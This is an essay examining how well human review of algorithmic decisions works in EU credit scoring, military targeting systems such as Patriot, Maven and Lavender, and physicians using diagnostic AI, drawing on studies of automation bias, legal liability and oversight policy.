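A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives a provider of credit-scoring software a reason to release its product in November 2027 and then avoid significant changes to the design.

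Some critics of the delay do not want stricter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they gave more time without fixing that problem.

In December 2026, the legal pressure on an EU lender to make human review meaningful therefore comes from the GDPR. A lender whose staff have no real power to depart from the score may be making solely automated decisions. The AI Act's direct requirement to give staff that power is still a year away.

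### Whether people can do what the law asks

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence contradicts. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by giving governments false confidence to adopt faulty tools and by letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility, since a person was supposedly in control.

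The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has taken up much of this criticism. Its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that operators have the authority to decide, and that humans and machines work better together. It counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, a reviewer who overturns more right recommendations than wrong ones does not provide meaningful oversight, however carefully they work.

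The document also warns against using a human to deflect accountability. It uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system, even if the operator had little control. The loan officer could easily take the blame in this way, because the file carries the officer's name but not the name of whoever designed the cut-off score.

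Blame can also move between companies. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. That is usually the developer when the harm comes from a biased score, but it is the employer when the harm comes from an impossible caseload.

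Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, said that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, but that such people get penalised for doing so. McClune also recalls a report that several contractors hired to grade a chatbot's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that reviewing software output all day may tempt people to delegate the task.

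Defenders of oversight duties can reply that Green's claim about ability is too general. A minority of judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, and Dane County's commissioners compared well with the PSA. Performance evidently depends on the task, the person and the information the software lacks. Experiments on ways to help reviewers have had mixed success.

Another reply is that the newer laws require competence instead of simply assuming it. Under Article 26, deployers must ensure that reviewers have competence, training, authority and support. This answers Green only if somebody checks that they do. Inspecting training records is easy but reveals little about whether reviewers catch errors, and measuring how often they catch them takes a lot of data. If a lender's software is wrong in 1 percent of cases, an audit of 200 decisions will contain two wrong recommendations on average,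 and about 13 percent of such audits will contain none. To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points, auditors would need about 96 wrong recommendations, and so about 9,600 decisions. They would also have to know which recommendations were wrong, and that is often impossible for refused loans.

The reply I find most persuasive is about purpose.

Article 22 gives people the right to put their side and contest a decision, which requires someone who can listen. Green's alternative does not provide this. It would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win democratic approval before adopting it. This could keep a bad fraud detector out of a benefits office, but it could not correct a mistake by a good one about a particular claimant. Green's criticism is therefore stronger against using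 human review as an excuse to deploy a faulty system than against requiring review of a system that has already passed other tests. The TechDispatch takes a similar position, keeping human oversight but recommending enough time for each review, fair working conditions, audits, sampling and feedback from the people affected.

### Accountability for the whole system

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than human review of individual decisions. British banks must already make named senior managers responsible for particular areas of their business, so a regulator would know whom to ask about a lending model.

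This approach suits how effective authority is distributed at the bank. The risk team's managers can change the cut-off and the rule about second signatures, and they can see patterns that no loan officer can. If the software wrongly refuses sound bakeries in one town, an officer sees a handful of plausible refusals, while head office can compare thousands of loans. But head office will never hear about the supermarket contract. Overall accountability is good at correcting errors that recur across many cases, while individual review is better suited to those that depend on one applicant's circumstances.

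A lender could combine the two by automating the first decision, where the law allows it, and having staff review only the decisions that applicants contest. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applications a year and its staff spend three minutes reviewing each one, or 500 hours in total. If 5 percent of those applicants contested an automated refusal, staff could spend an hour on each case in the same 500 hours, which is enough time to telephone the supermarket.

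The drawback is that people have to know they can object and have the energy to do so. Most of the American nursing-facility refusals were never appealed, although nearly all the appeals succeeded. A lender that relied on objections would need to make objecting easy, and its senior managers would have to be accountable for the refusals that nobody contested.

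## Military targeting systems and the officers who approve strikes

Nobody can reverse a missile strike the way a lender can reverse a wrong refusal after the applicant objects, so only a review before the strike can help the people it would hit. An air defence crew may have a minute for that review before an incoming missile arrives, while officers planning an attack on a warehouse may have weeks.

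### The Patriot errors of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) recounts that Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no reply, and the crew fired.

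The battery's operators had followed the rules of engagement and saw little to suggest a mistake. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably have been best, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

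Commanders then added a human check, and it failed too. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist who studied both incidents for the Army, describes the sequence. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. In automatic mode that order amounted to permission to fire, so the officer had authorised a launch without realising it. The missile hit a US Navy F-18 that was flying where the false track had placed the ballistic missile.

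Patriot's record explains some of the trust in it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But two of the 11 targets that American batteries fired on, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so the batteries mistakenly fired on only about one flight in 20,000. When real threats are this rare, even a very low rate of misclassification can make a large share of the alarms false.

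### What the inquiries wanted from operators

The British inquiry's published recommendations deal mainly with identification equipment and airspace coordination. The inquiry listed Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training among the contributory factors, but changing those was up to the US Army.

The American inquiries said more about the operator. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes an unclassified extract from the board's full report that also calls for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army's board of inquiry considered Patriot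 too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley's team wanted soldiers to make the final decisions, and added that a soldier who uncritically accepts the system's recommendation is not doing so.

Giving operators that role is hard when they have so little time. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain it, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

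By 2017 Hawley had come to doubt the arrangement. The Army had changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not lengthened training much. People are also poor at staying alert for hours in case an automated system makes a rare mistake. American air defence systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders considered it met if "a warm body" was at the console.

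Operators and their officers had the formal authority to fire or hold fire, but much of the effective authority lay with the people who had written the classification criteria and taught crews to trust them. After the F-18 incident, the Army's board still recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the order, for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

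### From sensor data to an approved strike

A targeting decision support system combines information from many sources and recommends what to attack. Unlike Patriot, which has its own radar and launchers, it usually has no weapon attached.

Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and a radio intercept places an enemy missile unit in the same area. The software matches the two reports by time and place and labels the truck a probable missile launcher. It nominates the truck as a target and ranks it above a fuel depot, because the truck may drive away. An analyst checks the identification. A commander, usually with a legal adviser, then considers whether the truck is a lawful target and how many civilians a strike might harm. The commander then approves or refuses the strike.

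The commander has formal authority over the strike, but each earlier stage limits what the commander sees. An analyst who has only the software's label and a cropped image can't easily notice that the intercept came from the next village. Staff also examine the top of the ranked list first and may never reach the bottom.

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included the American war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal, permanently managed programme by the end of the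 fiscal year. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has since opened the system to all its commands under an expanded licence. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) dates that licence to 1 October.

Most of those 100,000 people presumably never approve a strike, since Maven also gives commanders a general view of the battlefield. The number of targets also doesn't show how well anyone checked them. Stanley said that AI helps leaders make better decisions faster, but his figures covered only speed and volume. Evidence of better decisions would have to include how many nominations reviewers rejected and how many strikes hit the wrong target.

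### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations of nominal review concern Israel's war in Gaza and come from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Its main sources are six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and outsiders have had few ways to check their figures.

According to these officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike. The army manually checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections, found about 90 percent correct, and then approved its wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women.

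That check could only catch one kind of error. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's former phone. Many of them would be men, so they would pass the check. If one selection in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. That figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because being on the list did not mean being attacked, and some of the people flagged had loose connections to Hamas.

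The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

The reply and the officers' allegations may both be partly true, because some analysts may not have followed the directive. Much depends on what "independently" means. If Lavender flags a man because of his phone, and an analyst confirms the choice from the same phone's records, the analyst is relying on the same evidence as the software. An independent check would need other evidence, such as a recent report of who was carrying the phone.

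A statement on the Israeli military's website, quoted in *The Gospel* (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, 2023), says that the system gives an analyst recommendations, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's choice and the person's. This could be a sensible standard for the software, which should be as good as a careful analyst. But if analysts were also judged by it, every disagreement would look like a failure, as it would under the insurer's alleged target for matching predicted stays.

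If the officers' account is accurate, commanders kept formal authority over strikes, but much of the effective authority passed to whoever set Lavender's threshold. The officers said that superiors pressed for more targets and that lowering the threshold produced them. Changing it could add thousands of people to the list, more than any analyst could add by checking names one by one.

### A rule about weapons

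The main American policy on autonomy in war is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase doesn't require a person to approve every shot. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A Patriot crew facing a salvo of missiles might exercise judgement mostly in advance, by choosing the mode and the area to defend. The directive also requires testing and training. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though certain defensive systems supervised by a person are exempt.

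The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven doesn't meet that definition if an officer approves each target and a separate aircraft drops the bomb. The aircraft's guided bomb might count as semi-autonomous, but it satisfies the directive because a person selected its target. The directive allows software to find and rank possible targets for a semi-autonomous weapon as long as an operator keeps control of the selection. It sets no minimum time for the operator to spend on each target.

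Calling targeting software part of a weapon system seems strained when the same platform also tracks supplies and serves many different weapons. One could still argue for it, since the Pentagon usually defines a weapon system to include the equipment a weapon needs to work. Software that chose targets for a hurried officer might therefore avoid the special review that a missile would face if it chose the same targets itself.

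The law of armed conflict regulates attacks whatever technology the attacker uses. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the 1977 treaty that states the duty in this form, but both accept that attackers must take feasible precautions. A 20-second check might be all that is feasible against an incoming missile, but it is much harder to justify when the target is a man asleep at home whose name has been on a list for two weeks.

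### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that appears to cover advice as well as weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports on the interview he gave after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent first said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described a narrower commitment, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

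The two versions differ greatly in practice. If the commitment covers only major operations, a president can satisfy it by ordering a war, and software could then choose each of 13,000 targets. If it covers every decision, someone has to take part in choosing each target, though a single click could still count as being "involved".

Neither version appears in China's written account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). It says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the outcomes of the leaders' previous summit. They included an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing on who decides about strikes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,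 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

In an earlier and more precise understanding, reached in Lima in 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. That promise is also difficult to verify from outside. But nuclear launch decisions are few and only a handful of people make them, so those people are unlikely to face hundreds in a day.

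### Minutes per target

The average time available for each target is easy to calculate:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each reviewer works / nominations.

Suppose ten analysts each spend ten hours a day on reviews, which gives them 6,000 minutes between them.

| Nominations per day | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes |
| 18,000 | 20 seconds |

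Software can move an organisation down this table very quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that its analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day. To give each target the same attention at the new rate, the staff would have had to grow more than 700-fold. The software now finds the targets, which was part of the staff's work, so the increase needed is smaller, though still likely to be large.

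The Iran figures average about 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes around the clock. Each target could have received more review time than that, because many teams can work in parallel. With 100 analysts working ten hours a day, each target could have had nearly three hours of review, compared with about 17 minutes if there were ten analysts. The figures cover targets that US forces struck, so time spent on any rejected nominations would have left less for each of these. The Pentagon's public figures don't include the number of reviewers, which affects the time per target as much as the number of targets does.

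Adding analysts helps with the earlier stages of review, but not with final approval if only one commander can give it. If that commander had to approve all 342 cases in a twelve-hour day, each would get about two minutes. Militaries avoid this by delegating approval to more junior officers, who may have less experience and less freedom to refuse.

Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with about 20 people what had taken a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, each decision would get 72 seconds. With the same software, a staff of a few hundred could instead have had far more time per target than the 2003 staff had. The commanders who set the goal decide whether to use the saving for fewer people,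 more targets or closer review.

A longer list can also contain a higher share of mistakes, since lowering the threshold lets in weaker cases. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5 percent of 100 nominations are wrong and an hour's review of each catches 80 percent of the errors. One wrong target gets through. If the list grows to 1,000 nominations with 10 percent wrong, and six minutes' review of each catches 30 percent of the errors, then 70 get through. Wrong approvals increase seventyfold when the list grows tenfold, even though a person reviews every nomination.

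Time limits review, but reviewers may not use all the time they have. The officer who described the 20-second checks also spoke of doing dozens of them a day, and sixty such checks take only 20 minutes. On that account, the checks did not fill the officer's shift. According to the investigation, they were short because the army did not think low-ranking suspects were worth more of its staff's time. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 46 days. That would have been slow for the war's first weeks, but possible in a war that went on for many months.

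A commander could object that delaying strikes for review also endangers people, since a rocket crew that survives because its file was still in a queue may kill someone the next day. This is a good reason to review urgent targets first and to accept more risk of error with a launcher that is about to fire. It applies less to buildings and to people whose identity analysts can check before an opportunity to strike arises. For those targets, a military could limit each day's nominations to the number its reviewers can examine properly and defer the rest.

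## Physicians advised by diagnostic AI

Giving reviewers more time for each case helps only if they use it to question the advice. Physicians followed wrong advice in several experiments and ignored correct advice in other studies, even though they train for years and can usually examine the patient or order another test.

### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited people online who said they worked as physicians and asked them to treat 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

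The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
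|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The first result is easier to excuse. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of them got the drug. The labels would therefore have seemed correct to a physician who compared total recoveries, even though the physician's own choices had produced the difference. Only comparing the treated patients in each group would have exposed the error. A wrong prediction could stay hidden in a real hospital in the same way.

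That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. The physicians had left many patients untreated, so they could see that these patients did just as well. They still thought the drug worked, and that it worked better where the AI had predicted it would.

Physicians who thought well of AI, or of this system, did not treat patients significantly differently from those who didn't. This is another reason not to judge how much people rely on a system by asking how much they trust it.

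The physicians in these experiments knew only what they could learn about the disease from the labels and outcomes, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible in that position. Their earlier study found the same pattern in lay people who saw similar labels without being told that AI had produced them, so the physicians may have been deferring to an official-looking category rather than to AI in particular.

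More realistic cases produced a similar result. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in April 2026, of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, apparently an earlier report of the same trial, gives the design. Physicians registered in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 76 percent, compared with 90 percent for the physicians who got unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

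Ashoo also reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8 percent of the false statements in medical information from the same model. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The model dates from 2024. Newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes, but that also gives clinicians less practice at catching them.

Experience helps physicians somewhat when AI advice is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82 percent and 46 percent of the time.

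### Clinicians who kept their own wrong answers

The opposite error dominates in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which analyses more than 15,000 decisions from four studies of diagnosis. It reports 330 clinicians, although the four groups it describes add up to 314. Each clinician gave a first answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. Most of the AI systems were simulated, and their advice was right in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

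Two ratios summarise what clinicians did when the advice conflicted with their first answer. One compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer with the odds of switching when the advice was right. The other compares the odds of giving up a right answer with the odds of keeping it when the advice was wrong. A ratio above 1 means clinicians made the error more often than they avoided it.

| Study | Clinicians | Kept a wrong answer against right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
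|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 6.94 | 0.02 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| All four | 314 | 2.00 | 0.19 |

Clinicians whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice about two-thirds of the time, and those whose first answer was correct accepted wrong advice about one-sixth of the time. About 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study, so it largely determines the overall figures.

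Clinicians' final answers matched the software's advice in 79 percent of cases, but they had changed their minds in only 8 percent. When they agreed with the software, they had usually reached the same answer before seeing its advice. A hospital that measured only agreement could mistake this for deference.

Campagner and colleagues conclude that the MRI radiologists ignored correct advice too often. But these radiologists were right 79 percent of the time on their own, and the simulated system was right 80 percent of the time. When two equally accurate readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, neither has a general reason to defer to the other. The clinicians reading heart traces had more to gain from the advice, since they were right 56 percent of the time on their own and the advice was right 70 percent of the time. Having to record a first answer may also have made people more attached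 to it.

### A stethoscope that few doctors kept using

Doctors can also under-use a system by never asking for its advice. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the stethoscope and 109 to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals, and software then indicates whether the patient may have heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease.

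After a year, practices with the device were diagnosing heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it, with a margin of error from 0.86 to 1.02. The trial therefore found no benefit from supplying it. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months.

Doctors used the stethoscope so little that the trial is better evidence about adoption than about the software. The 972 clinicians who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with roughly 702,000 patients. Even if they never examined the same patient twice, they examined fewer than 2 percent of those patients. If the patients they examined were at average risk, doubling their rate of diagnosis would have raised the practices' total number of diagnoses by less than 2 percent.

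Patients examined with the device did receive a heart failure diagnosis 2.33 times as often as apparently similar patients in the other practices. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why this is weaker evidence. The trial assigned practices at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine, and the researchers could include only about half of those patients in this comparison. The difference could come from the device or from the doctors' choice of patients.

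Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the trial, told Imperial BRC, the research centre that supported it, that some practices used the device less because it added steps and was poorly integrated with patient records. False alarms may also have discouraged use. According to Digital Health, two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. That can be acceptable for a screening test, because a further test confirms or rules out the condition. But the doctor hears about each false alarm and may never learn which unexamined patients had heart failure.

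### How both errors occur in one profession

Physicians seem to defer most when they have little information or judgment of their own to weigh against the advice. In the drug experiments, they had only a label and a series of outcomes. The MRI radiologists had a scan, their training and an answer they had already written down. The only radiologists who did not clearly favour their own wrong answers were those with low confidence who received advice without an explanation. The same physician could therefore accept a false label for an unfamiliar drug and dismiss a correct warning about a knee.

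This would work well if physicians were confident mainly when they were right. The MRI results suggest that they often aren't.

Effort also matters, since busy physicians may follow a label that is already on the screen but neglect a stethoscope they have to fetch from a drawer. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that automation bias is a particular risk when clinicians are short of time or have a high workload, and that they may review AI output less carefully to get the time savings it was supposed to bring.

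A general warning to be sceptical of AI could therefore do harm. It might help physicians who defer too much to catch more of the AI's errors, but it would also lead those who already reject good advice to reject more of it.

### Physicians compared with AI working alone

Diagnostic AI now outperforms physicians in a growing number of tests. The *International Business Times UK* article "Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing" (2026) describes a study in which Microsoft's system diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose medical tests with a lower estimated cost.

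In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that a physician's supervision can make diagnostic AI worse. Physicians Practice (2026) quotes their conclusion that where AI is consistently better than people, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids". They think AI alone will probably soon provide better care in five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they expect AI to work autonomously in some clinical settings by 2030.

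The accuracy condition from the loan example shows how this could happen. Suppose a system is right in 95 percent of cases and physicians catch 15.8 percent of its errors, the rate at which the junior clinicians caught false statements. Their overrides would make the final decisions less accurate than the system's recommendations if they rejected more than about one in 120 correct recommendations. The physicians in the studies by Campagner and colleagues rejected correct advice far more often than that when their initial answer was different.

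According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated exams. A written case already contains the relevant facts, but in a clinic someone has to notice that the patient is short of breath, ask about the medicine they stopped taking and spot that the blood result is a month old. A physician who does this well gives the software information it would otherwise lack, even if the software is better at drawing conclusions from it.

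Physicians' organisations defend a larger role for doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, insisted in a framework published in August that doctors remain central to care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In October the AMA and five specialist societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors, saying such claims diminished physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Whether a physician should have the last word on a scan depends on whether the physician or the AI reads scans better.

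I think the case for the physician's final say is now much weaker for diagnosis than for treatment. A diagnosis usually has a right answer. If trials with real patients show that software alone finds more cancers with no more false alarms, a rule that lets a radiologist overrule it will lead to more deaths unless the radiologist's overrides are mostly correct. Choosing a treatment also depends on what the patient wants, such as whether relief from pain is worth a risky operation. The patient, who has to consent, generally makes the final decision about treatment, and the physician is an adviser too.

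### The legal risk of disagreeing

American medical boards, which license and discipline physicians, hold the physician responsible. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy adopted by their national federation, the FSMB, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI", as Ashoo quotes it, and accountable for any resulting harm. On this view, physicians remain accountable when they follow the software's recommendation, though the policy recognises that they may be unable to explain how the system reached it.

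Juries may be harsher on physicians who don't follow a diagnostic AI's advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and first published in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the description of the AI changed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the figures for the brain bleed case.

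| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

It makes some sense to blame the radiologist more in the last version, since the flag was a reason to look again. But participants saw only one flag, which was correct, while the radiologist may have seen dozens of false ones that week. Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

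Radiologists can have a strong incentive to defer to the AI even when a flag is probably false. Suppose a radiologist sees 1,000 flags a year that look wrong, and 10 of them are real bleeds. If the radiologist dismisses them all and a missed bleed leads to a trial, the patient would win about 73 percent of the time on these figures. If the radiologist orders a further scan for all 1,000, the risk of being sued for a missed bleed almost disappears, but 990 people have a scan they didn't need. Those extra scans may be worthwhile for brain bleeds but may not be for small nodules that would never have harmed the patient. The radiologist has the same legal reason to order the scan in both cases.

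*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect brain bleeds. Of these, 32 percent were concerned about their legal position when overriding the tool. Only 6 percent said they looked less carefully after the AI found nothing, although people may not notice or report such a habit.

The effect extends beyond radiology and American juries. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge physicians who accept or reject treatment advice from AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.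 Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 to what extent other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a physician who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The 248 German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, physicians received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it. So the choice to accept or reject the advice affected ratings most when the advice matched normal practice, and a physician who departed from both was rated lowest. The differences are modest, though, and even the lowest average was on the favourable side of the scale.

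None of these participants heard witnesses or argued with other jurors, and Bettelheim notes that there are few real precedents. But fear of a lawsuit is enough to make physicians practise defensively, even if they don't know how a court would rule.

One partial remedy is to show that the physician exercised independent judgement. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study by Bernstein's team, in which the share of mock jurors who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty fell from nearly 75 percent to 53 percent if the radiologist had checked the scan a second time. A second reading protects careful radiologists, but it takes time, and a hospital could come to require it mainly to create a record.

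### Testing the moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the criticism after these accidents fell on the operators and pilots. A physician counts as a moral crumple zone only if they had little control over the error, take most of the blame for it, and thereby shield whoever had more control.

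The evidence for the second condition is fairly good. *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025) presents a brief in *JAMA Health Forum* on how AI could add to physicians' burdens. As Bettelheim reports it, the brief argues that people see physicians as controlling the technology and so consider them more liable than the vendor, the health system or the regulator.

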